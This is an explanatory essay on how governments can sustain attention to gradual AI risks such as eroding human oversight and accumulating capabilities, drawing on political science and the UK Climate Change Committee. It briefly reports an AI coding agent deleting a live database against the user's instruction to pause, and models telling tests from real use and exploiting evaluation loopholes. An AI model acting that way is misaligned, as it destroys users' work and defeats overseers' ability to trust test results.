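# How institutions can keep attention on slow-moving AI risks

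## What are slow-moving AI risks, and why does attention to them fade?

A slow-moving AI risk is a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) that builds up through many small changes, none of which is alarming alone. Some authors call it accumulative risk. The better-known fear is a sudden disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, which would attract attention by itself. A gradual change may never produce a day on which a minister has to answer questions about it, so continued attention depends largely on how institutions are designed. One example is the erosion of oversight, in which people's practical ability to check, correct or stop AI systems gradually shrinks. Another is capability accumulation, in which AI systems steadily become able to do more and can cross a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

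### How acceptable steps add up

A public agency that decides disability benefit claims might buy an AI system to draft a decision on each one. At first, caseworkers read every file and treat the draft as a second opinion. After a year of good drafts, managers tell them to read only the files that the system marks as doubtful. A year later, the system issues routine decisions itself, and a small team handles appeals. The agency then stops training recruits to assess claims from scratch, because few will ever need to. Managers can defend each step, since it saves money and the error rate looked fine beforehand. By the end, nobody at the agency can run the caseload without the system or tell whether its standards have drifted, though the law may still name a human official as responsible for every decision.

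The total change stays hidden partly because managers compare each step with the one before it and never with the starting point. Their evidence also gets weaker. The early error rate came from caseworkers who read every file, but once caseworkers read only the doubtful ones, managers have a less reliable error rate to justify the next step.

The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, reports in its review *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that applications of AI are extending from processing information to supporting decisions and then to carrying out tasks. The review cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said at least one part of their organisation regularly used AI. These figures don't show how much organisations still check AI's work, since an organisation can use AI heavily and check it well.

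AI capabilities can build up over a series of product releases. Suppose a regulator accepts any new model that scores no more than 10 per cent above its predecessor on a test of some dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack. If eight models in a row each score 10 per cent higher, the score grows by a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, so the regulator has approved more than a doubling without seeing a large increase in any one release. The World Internet Conference points out that capabilities can also grow without a new model, because an existing one can do more once somebody connects it to software, databases and other AI systems. These risks are "slow-moving" in the sense that each step is small, but the total can still grow fast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from more than 100 experts, estimates that AI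 agents can reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

According to the same review, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By this account, the companies did not know which release had crossed the dangerous level, or whether any had. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

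The two cases also reinforce each other. An agency trusts a more capable model more and gives it more of the caseworkers' job. With fewer people who understand the job, the agency is then less able to notice what the next model can do.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe assumes a single turning point. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The decisive hypothesis attributes this risk to abrupt, large-scale events. The usual example is a system far more intelligent than people that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes the resources they live on. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's main systems until a triggering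 event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

Decisive and accumulative catastrophes also start and spread differently. A decisive catastrophe starts from one source, spreads through almost every system and accelerates in one direction. When many AI systems disrupt particular clusters of institutions, the result can be an accumulative catastrophe, which worsens as the disruptions interact and the capacity for self-correction shrinks. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imagined 2040 in which years of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have worn down trust. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments facing crises at home fail to coordinate.

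Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but the hypothesis also requires a collapse without recovery, which the pandemic did not produce. The second objection is that tracking so many small effects may be impossible. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to build better monitoring, with critical thresholds and early-warning signals, though she leaves identifying both to later research.

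The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is useful even to a reader who doubts the extinction scenario, because the same build-up could do serious harm well short of extinction. To govern decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

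### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's account still ends with a trigger, which at least makes news. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They think the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without human work. Employers need workers, so money reaches households. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them.

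If AI takes over the work, people are needed less, and with less income and leverage they also have less deliberate influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend little on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier.

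People can lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to rivals that hand over control, and companies and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Oversight boards may remain in place but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay comfortable while their share of influence falls. The relative form is harder for a government to notice because the economy may grow throughout.

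The argument is a chain of conditional claims, and the most demanding one, that AI will substitute for human thinking across nearly all kinds of work, is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues regard legal requirements for human oversight mostly as stopgaps, because the more a requirement costs, the more a company gains by getting around it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved and no single defining event. A government that wants to act on such a process has no obvious culprit to pursue. According to the paper, much of the work of managing this risk lies downstream, in how society adapts to AI and meets people's economic needs.

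Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theories of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often organised against new technologies, reinterpreted them or declined to adopt them. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch, reverse or jump. The criticism is fair to the scenarios but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, since they do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the companies' growing wealth would let them shape both policy and opinion. Opposition does arise, as the surge of public concern about AI in autumn 2026 showed. But it would have to last for decades to restrain a process that runs that long, and the evidence on public concern gives little reason to expect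 that it will.

### Why gradual harms are hard to see

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, trace the difficulty to salience, attribution and measurement.

Salience is the prominence of an issue in people's minds. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer from a chatbot and inspect it, but a user's slowly growing reliance on the chatbot leaves no equally clear record. The World Internet Conference describes a July 2025 incident in which an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform urgently added safeguards, including separating test and live databases. If the agent had only led the company's engineers to stop reading its code, there would have been no incident to report and no urgent repair.

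It is hard to tell whether AI caused a slow change because such changes have several causes at once. If a person grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot use may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both. Li and colleagues discuss a four-week randomised experiment in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more did fare worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the experiment does not establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Similarly, if an agency's decisions worsen over five years as it uses AI, budget cuts and staff turnover could also explain the decline.

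To measure a slow-moving harm, researchers must choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, which a test of single answers mostly avoids. An average can also hide harm to a particular group. Evidence therefore arrives late, which worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

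Li and colleagues use these difficulties to argue for trajectory neglect, the thesis that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They do not rank accumulative harms above existential threats or assume the two are equally severe. They also do not treat every change in a user as damage, and they note studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They use social media to identify mechanisms worth investigating, without assuming that chatbots have the same effects.

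Li and colleagues infer that less visible risks are neglected, but they do not measure how much attention each kind of risk receives. Most of their examples also concern individuals talking with a chatbot. They mention institutions that rely repeatedly on similar AI recommendations, but applying their argument to oversight inside government extends it.

### The issue-attention cycle

Poor visibility explains why a slow risk struggles to win attention. It does not explain why attention drains away once an issue has won it. The best-known account of that comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who in 1972 used the environment to describe what he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

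1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists, and the people it harms or a few experts may know about it, but the wider public takes little notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after a dramatic event. The public is alarmed and also confident that enough effort will solve the problem without any fundamental change to society.
3. People gradually realise the cost. A real solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
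4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the cost, others are simply bored, and by then a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue sits in limbo with occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of alarm often carry on.

Simonpoli (2023) cites the murder of George Floyd as an example of an event that starts the second stage, and notes that racism in America persisted after media coverage declined.

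Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people do not suffer from it directly, it arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it does not stay exciting for long. Erosion of oversight fits closely, because few people receive a wrong decision, many share the savings, and staffing rules are dull to read about. Capability accumulation fits less well, because each new model makes news, but the coverage is mostly about the product and tends to treat each launch as a separate story.

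Downs relied on his own observation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in the organisation of the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished a federal body, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. For the environment, 67 per cent of the changes fell in the 1970s, which in their data runs to mid-1982. Peaks came at the height of public concern or just after it.

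Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five policy areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. However, housing, which peaked in the 1940s, shows no such rise in the same data, and Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that a government can reorganise its departments without changing any policy. Still, the result qualifies the gloomy reading of Downs, because some of the institutions that governments build during a period of alarm outlast it.

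Voters may still want the government to deal with a problem after they stop mentioning it. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review in Resources of a decade of US opinion polls, found that support for environmental protection had held up even though pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the country's biggest problems.

### Few issues at once, and change in bursts

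Downs's account concerns the public. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why governments behave in a similar way. Policymakers receive more reports, statistics and lobbying than they have time to consider, and a cabinet or legislature can deal seriously with only a few issues at once. It leaves the rest to specialist committees, agencies and the interest groups around them, which mostly make small adjustments. When an issue does get the attention of the cabinet or legislature, policy can change a lot quickly before it settles again. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and they support it with records of American policymaking since the Second World War.

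A system that responds in bursts handles slow risks badly. Each month's evidence is too slight to displace other items on the agenda, so the response falls further behind. When the response comes, it may be hurried and shaped more by the event that prompted it than by the underlying trend. One burst of reform per decade might be enough for a problem that changes over a century, but it is poorly suited to the accumulation of AI capabilities, because several generations of models can appear between bursts.

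### Three meanings of attention

In discussions of AI policy, "attention" can mean press coverage, politicians' interest, or staff time required by law, and these fade at different rates. Editors decide each day whether to cover an issue. Ministers and legislators may pursue one for months, through speeches, hearings and bills, until an election or another crisis intervenes. An official who is legally required and funded to examine a problem every year keeps doing so until someone repeals the duty or cuts the funding.

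Staff time of this kind would help in both of the cases above. An auditor required to re-decide a sample of benefit claims from scratch every year would detect drifting standards without any scandal. An official required to compare each new AI model with the best one from three years earlier, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would see the doubling that release-by-release approval conceals. But officials can perform these duties faithfully while nobody with power reads the results, so staff time is of limited use unless it sometimes leads politicians to take an interest.

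The devices that governments use against fading attention aim mostly at this durable kind, and most of the experience with them comes from climate policy, pensions and infrastructure:

- A standing body is a permanent institution with a continuing duty to watch one problem, unlike a commission that reports once and dissolves. Some laws add a duty to respond, which obliges the government to answer the body's advice publicly within a set time.
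- A mandated review is a reassessment that the law requires by a fixed date or at fixed intervals.
- A sunset clause is a provision under which a law, power or body expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- An automatic trigger is a rule that changes policy, or forces a decision, when a chosen measure crosses a set level. A backstop is a trigger that takes effect only if decision-makers fail to agree on something else.
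- A long-horizon indicator is a measure that an organisation publishes in comparable form over many years to show a slow trend.

Some of these mechanisms affect politicians and journalists as well as officials. A sunset clause gives politicians a deadline, because the law expires if they do nothing, and a well-known indicator can give journalists a reason to return to a subject. An automatic trigger that changes policy directly can work even when neither group is interested, as long as somebody keeps measuring what sets it off.

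## Could governments rely on crises instead?

Standing bodies, mandated reviews and other permanent measures cost money every year and can be cut in any budget. A government could instead accept that political attention comes in bursts and prepare for the next one. On this view, large reforms usually follow shocks, so permanent measures matter less than having a good plan ready when a shock comes.

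American history supports this view. Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, but according to the CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform*, the agency did little more than collate other departments' reports until the shocks of the Korean War. The political scientist Jordan Tama gives two examples from public finance in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). In 1982 the federal pension scheme, Social Security, was about to run short of money, and a commission under Alan Greenspan gave both parties the political cover to agree on a rescue. The federal deficit set no such deadline, and when another commission proposed spending cuts and tax rises in 2010, only 11 of its 18 members backed the plan and neither the president nor Congress adopted it. Tama blames the divided vote and the plan's unpopular contents as well as the lack of a sense of crisis.

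### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as a disaster, that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such an event exposes a harm that people had overlooked and brings together groups that want something done about it. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that the effect varies over time and across policy areas.

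John Kingdon, another American political scientist, describes three processes that run largely independently. Officials and the public notice problems. Experts, civil servants and campaigners work on proposals, often for years and without a particular problem in mind. Elections and changes in national mood affect what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a short period in which somebody can match an available proposal to a recognised problem while politicians are willing to act. A disaster or an election can open one. Advocates who start working out a proposal only after a window opens will probably be too late.

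Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, tested part of this argument on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He compared commissions that the government formed after a disaster or scandal with those it formed in calmer times to advance a policy. The crisis commissions were more likely to change policy, even after he controlled for other influences. He notes the irony that these commissions tend to achieve more reform even though presidents often appoint them to deflect blame. However, as the reviewer Erik Dahl observes in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012), Tama counts a commission as successful if the government adopts its ideas, whether or not the new policy works or lasts.

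### Warnings before and after September 2001

American counterterrorism policy allows a closer comparison, because commissions examined the same weaknesses before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Aspin–Brown Commission reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War and made 39 recommendations in its 1996 report. It wanted the agencies to direct more of their human spying at targets that are hard to penetrate, such as terrorist groups. It also wanted them to require a posting in another agency before promoting anyone to the senior ranks, so that officers would learn to share information. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, announced such a requirement in the late 1990s. According to *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), every agency ignored him, including the CIA, which he ran.

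In the decade before the attacks, twelve commissions, official reviews and think-tank studies, including Aspin–Brown, made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence. Zegart traced what happened to them. By September 2001 the government had fully carried out 35, or 10 per cent, and several of those only called for further study. It had partly carried out 30 and taken no action on 268. Zegart could not establish how far the other seven had been carried out.

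The agencies failed to adapt even though national leaders were paying attention to terrorism. From 1994, the director of central intelligence gave Congress a public threat assessment every year, and each one included terrorism. President Clinton also mentioned terrorism in every State of the Union address from that year. In February 2001, Tenet testified that it was the greatest threat to national security. Zegart attributes the failure to the agencies' habits, politicians' weak incentives to reorganise them, and a system of government that gives opponents many chances to block a law. This case suggests that an annual report may not be enough, since the agencies changed little even though the reports arrived on time and leaders accepted them.

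The Hart–Rudman Commission had a wider brief, covering all of national security. Its 14 members worked for two and a half years. In 1999 they warned that attacks would probably kill Americans on American soil, possibly in large numbers. Their final report, of 31 January 2001, made 50 recommendations. The best known was to create a homeland security agency combining the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the federal disaster agency. They also recommended that a single committee in each house of Congress oversee homeland security.

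According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, newspapers ran a few stories on the commission's final report, and Congress held about half a dozen short hearings that touched on it. Only two senators from the subcommittee attended the 3 April hearing. Salon's *We predicted it* (2001), published two days after the attacks, reported that in May the White House had set the commission's proposals aside and announced that Vice President Dick Cheney would study domestic terrorism instead. Cheney's task force had barely begun work by September. The commission had dissolved in February, but its co-chair Gary Hart recalls in *Unheeded Warnings* that he went to see the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, on 6 September to warn her again.

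After the attacks, journalists rediscovered the report. Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and his co-chair Warren Rudman to testify, then introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined about 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that there would have been no department without the commission. The department took in many more bodies than the four the commission had named, but its central idea was the one the White House had set aside in May 2001, and the attacks did much to revive it.

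The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, made 41 recommendations in July 2004. They included a director of national intelligence with authority across the agencies, and a national counterterrorism centre. These proposals addressed the lack of coordination that the studies of the 1990s had described. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes at first, but public support was strong and Congress passed them within the year.

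Adoption was slower for the rest of the list. After their mandate ended in August 2004, the commissioners continued to educate the public and check progress through an organisation they founded. ASIS's *9/11 Commission Dismayed by Inaction* (2005) reports that they found "some progress" on nine of 28 recommendations and rated the other 19 lower. By 2011, nine of the 41 recommendations remained unfinished, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tenth Anniversary Report Card*.

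Those figures are far better than Zegart's 10 per cent, but the comparison is rough. Different people judged the two sets of proposals, and the 9/11 Commission's had seven years to take effect, while Hart–Rudman's had less than eight months before the attacks. A proposal that both commissions made is a better test of how much the shock mattered. Both asked Congress to consolidate its oversight of homeland security, and neither succeeded. The Annenberg Public Policy Center cites a count of more than 100 committees and subcommittees that still claimed some authority over the new department in 2011–13. After the attacks, legislators were willing to reorganise the executive branch but not to give up their own committees' powers.

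The attacks therefore led the government to adopt one large proposal that was ready and clearly connected to them, as the rival view predicts. They did much less for duller measures, and the pressure to finish the list came from commissioners who had formed something like a standing body. Adoption also did not undo the harm. Rudman thought that even if the government had accepted every Hart–Rudman recommendation immediately, it probably would not have stopped the attacks.

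### Do voters reward preparation?

A politician who reads this history might reasonably conclude that preparation wins few votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on natural disasters in the United States. They collected county-level results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They also added up federal spending in each county over the three years before each election, both on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They accounted for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote in the county.

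If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief by type, they found that direct payments to individuals won votes but money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not.

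Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Because damage was so much larger than preparedness spending, each extra dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. After allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, they put the full value of a dollar at about $15. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next project might return less, and it doesn't directly measure the value of spending on AI oversight. But it does show that waiting for a disaster can be expensive, even when the government spends freely afterwards.

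*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters care only about relief. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans reported in the paper, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures, which suggests that support for prevention extends beyond survey answers.

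Both sets of findings can be true. The survey explained what prevention was and which governor had funded it. In a real election, most voters hear about relief, because it follows a newsworthy event, but hear little about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation. If they are right, politicians neglect preparation partly because few voters notice it, and publicity could change their incentives. Slow-moving AI risks are harder to publicize, because most people know what a flood looks like but few can picture an agency that can no longer check its own software.

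### The surge of concern in autumn 2026

AI drew a burst of political attention from September 2026 without a disaster on the scale of 2001. That month, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk had surged after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning of human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had also quit by early October, according to Digital Market Reports.

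Senate negotiators were already drafting a bill. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said they concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

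According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties in November's congressional elections campaigned on job losses, household bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The surge therefore extended beyond sudden catastrophe. Job losses can build up gradually, and they are central to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. But the gradual harms raised in the campaign were ones that voters could connect with their own wages, bills or children.

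Erosion of oversight had no comparable place in the Senate draft or in those campaign themes. A power to block releases applies to the company that makes a model, so it would not help an agency whose staff had stopped reading the model's decisions. That power could address capability accumulation only if officials compared each model with a fixed starting point instead of with its predecessor. This evidence covers one bill and one campaign, and a systematic count of press coverage might give a different result.

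A surge of attention to one risk can also draw attention away from others. After September 2001 the US government reorganised much of its emergency management around terrorism. Birkland argued in a co-written 2008 article that the resulting neglect of natural hazards had weakened the government's capacity to manage disasters before Hurricane Katrina (summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*). A government preoccupied with biological weapons could similarly move its few AI specialists away from slower-moving risks.

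### Baird's case for a six-month commission

Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a way to use the moment. Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months, in time for the new Congress to act in the spring of 2027. Its members would include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public-interest representatives and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

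- What should the federal government do about AI, and what capabilities must it build?
- What are the duties of those who develop AI and those who deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information, so that regulators see risks before they turn into harm?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

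Baird wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies to start at once, without waiting for the commission to report. The case for speed rests partly on the work of the Markle Foundation, which Baird once led. In April 2002, before the 9/11 Commission existed, the foundation convened a task force that spent six months on a plan for sharing intelligence between agencies. By Baird's account, agencies began to carry out the plan while the 9/11 Commission was still absorbing the plan's ideas, and Congress later wrote those ideas into law.

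The Markle example fits the rival view well, since a prepared plan was available when the official inquiry needed one. Baird also cites the Aspin–Brown Commission, a less encouraging precedent. She credits it with urging a shift towards threats such as terrorism years before most Americans saw the danger. But on Zegart's evidence, by the time the danger arrived, the agencies had made few of the changes that the commission and similar studies had recommended.

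Tama's results raise further doubts about the design. He found that commissions had more influence when the executive branch created them and when their mandate was narrow, but Baird proposes a congressional commission with four very broad questions. He also attributes the split in the 2010 deficit commission partly to the fact that 12 of its members were serving in Congress and faced the usual party pressures. But the six-month deadline answers one of his criticisms, that Congress is slow to set up commissions and lets the opportunity pass, and the 9/11 Commission succeeded even though Congress had created it.

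The proposed commission's questions suit slow-moving risks better than its lifespan does. Its questions about deployers and early information could both lead it to examine the erosion of oversight. But Baird doesn't say who would check, five years later, whether agencies had kept the staff and skills that the commission recommended. The 9/11 commissioners had to found their own organisation to do that kind of work.

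### When the crisis comes too late, or never

Relying on crises is tolerable, though harmful, for floods and terrorist attacks because a government that failed to prepare usually survives with the means to do better next time. It can build a levee after a flood or merge agencies after an attack. A slow-moving AI risk may leave a government unable to make such corrections.

A slow-moving risk may never produce a crisis. In the benefits agency described earlier, wrong decisions might rise so slowly that no day is noticeably worse than the one before, and they might fall on people who rarely appeal. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also happen without a crisis, because a comfortable public has little reason to demand an inquiry.

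A crisis could also arrive after the government has lost the means to recover. Suppose that in the agency's tenth year a newspaper discovers thousands of unlawful refusals, and the minister orders human officials to decide every claim again. By then the experienced caseworkers have retired, the agency has trained nobody to replace them, and it has no recent decisions made without the system to use as a standard. The scandal has made reform politically possible, but returning the decisions to people would take years. Capability accumulation can create a similar problem. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, the government cannot recall the copies, however strongly the public demands action.

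Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments start to build capacity only when AI's risks and benefits are unmistakable, they will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and invest in the ability to regulate later. The measures they propose include reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and staff who can test models. They accept much of the rival view, since they would still leave the largest decisions until the evidence is clearer. But nearly all of these measures need people who work on them continuously, so preparing for a shock requires some of the permanent institutions that supporters of the rival view hoped to avoid.

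A standing body with proposals ready could make better use of a crisis than the Hart–Rudman commission did. That commission had dissolved before the attacks, and its plan came back because journalists and a senator remembered it. A standing body could update its proposals each year, draft the legal text and send staff to brief ministers in the first week. It could also use a different kind of crisis to propose measures against slow risks. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, it might propose requiring every agency that uses AI to show that its staff can still do the work without it. The attack would give legislators a new reason to agree.

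The homeland security department is a single case, and the failure to reform congressional oversight shows that people can defeat even a well-prepared proposal that threatens their powers. The annual terrorism assessments of the 1990s also show that agencies can stay almost unchanged despite years of accurate warnings. In the long periods between shocks, a standing body would have to bring about more change than those assessments did.

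## Does a standing expert body keep a slow problem in front of politicians?

When leaders accept warnings but agencies ignore them, one possible remedy is to have an independent body issue the warnings and require the government to reply. Britain has done this for climate change since 2008. The Climate Change Committee, a small group of experts, advises on how fast the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions and reports every year on its progress. It is the oldest national climate advisory body of its kind. Researchers have counted how often politicians cite the committee and how often the government accepts its advice, which makes it an unusually good test of a standing body.

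### How the Climate Change Act works

The committee's powers come from the Climate Change Act 2008, which the Conservative Party pledged in 2025 to repeal. The Act begins with a distant goal, which was originally to cut the country's emissions by at least 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 the target became net zero, meaning the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits.

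A goal for 2050 requires little from a minister today, so the Act divides the years before then into five-year carbon budgets. Each budget caps the country's total emissions for its period, and Parliament sets it about twelve years before the period begins. The deadline for setting the 2033–37 budget, for example, was mid-2021. The long notice gives departments and investors time to plan. It also makes a tight budget easier to vote for than to meet, because the politicians who vote for it have usually left office before anyone has to meet it.

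Before Parliament votes, the committee recommends a level for the budget. *Advising national climate policy makers* (Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, 2022) lists nine matters that the Act obliges the committee to consider, including climate science, technology, the public finances and energy policy. The committee then reports to Parliament each year on progress and makes detailed policy recommendations. The government has a duty to respond publicly to each report within about three months, but it does not have to accept any of the committee's advice.

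A separate cycle covers adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves. Every five years the government assesses the risks and then publishes a programme for dealing with them. A sub-committee, now called the Adaptation Committee, reports on that programme every two years.

The committee is cheap to run. In its first decade it spent about £3.7 million a year and employed about 30 staff, according to Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan's *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (2018). It cannot change policy itself, so its influence depends on the embarrassment a critical report causes and the risk that a campaign group will take ministers to court for neglecting their legal duties.

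Parliament has mostly followed the committee's advice on targets. The table sets out the main decisions up to 2016, drawn from the same report.

| Decision | What the committee advised | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 target (2008) | Cut emissions by at least 80% from 1990 | Adopted it |
| Budgets for 2008–22 (2009) | Cut emissions by 34% by 2020, and by 42% if countries reached a global deal | Adopted the 34% path; no deal followed |
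| Budget for 2023–27 (2011) | Cut emissions by 50% by 2025 and tighten earlier budgets | Adopted the 50% path subject to a review; left earlier budgets alone |
| Review of that budget (2014) | Keep it | Kept it |
| Budget for 2028–32 (2016) | Cut emissions by 57% by 2030 and count international shipping | Adopted the 57% path; left shipping out |

The 2011 decision is the most revealing. The Treasury and others opposed the committee's advice, and the consensus behind the Act had weakened. The budget survived because ministers could change it only by openly rejecting published advice, and when they reviewed it three years later, the committee told them they had no legal or economic grounds for changing it. The proposal to tighten the earlier budgets required someone to act, and it quietly lapsed.

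### How often politicians cite the committee

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, built a dataset of every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. According to their 2018 report, members of both houses mentioned the committee or its adaptation sub-committee 856 times in 379 sittings between December 2008 and May 2018. From 2010 to 2017 they mentioned it almost five times as often as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the leading international authority on climate science.

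Annual mentions of the committee rose from about 55 in 2010 to well over 100 in 2015 and 2016, then fell in 2017. Averchenkova and colleagues suggest that Parliament paid less attention to climate change after the Brexit referendum of June 2016. The committee's share of the climate debate still grew. For every 100 times that members said "climate change", they named the committee about 7 times in 2010 and 13 times in 2017. But the committee does not seem to have stopped Brexit from drawing Parliament's attention away from climate change.

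Labour members made 287 of the 484 mentions of the committee in the House of Commons, and Conservatives made 118. Ministers and their opposition counterparts made 78 per cent of the Commons mentions, with opposition spokespeople making the most. No prime minister had mentioned the committee. Labour was in opposition for most of the period, so it is unclear from the counts whether its members cited the committee so often because they were in opposition or because Labour had a particular interest in it. Either way, the committee gave the government's critics a trusted source that they had their own reasons to keep using.

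The researchers read the six debates in which the two houses approved the first five carbon budgets to see how members used the committee's advice. Members criticised the committee in fewer than 13 per cent of their references to it. Where they took a position on the government in these references, it was critical about two-thirds of the time. Every member who cited the committee to call for action wanted more action. Nine members of the House of Lords criticised the committee's analysis in 2009, but nobody did in 2016. Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the committee acts mainly as a "knowledge broker", a supplier of information that all sides trust. They found little sign that the government used the committee merely to justify decisions already made.

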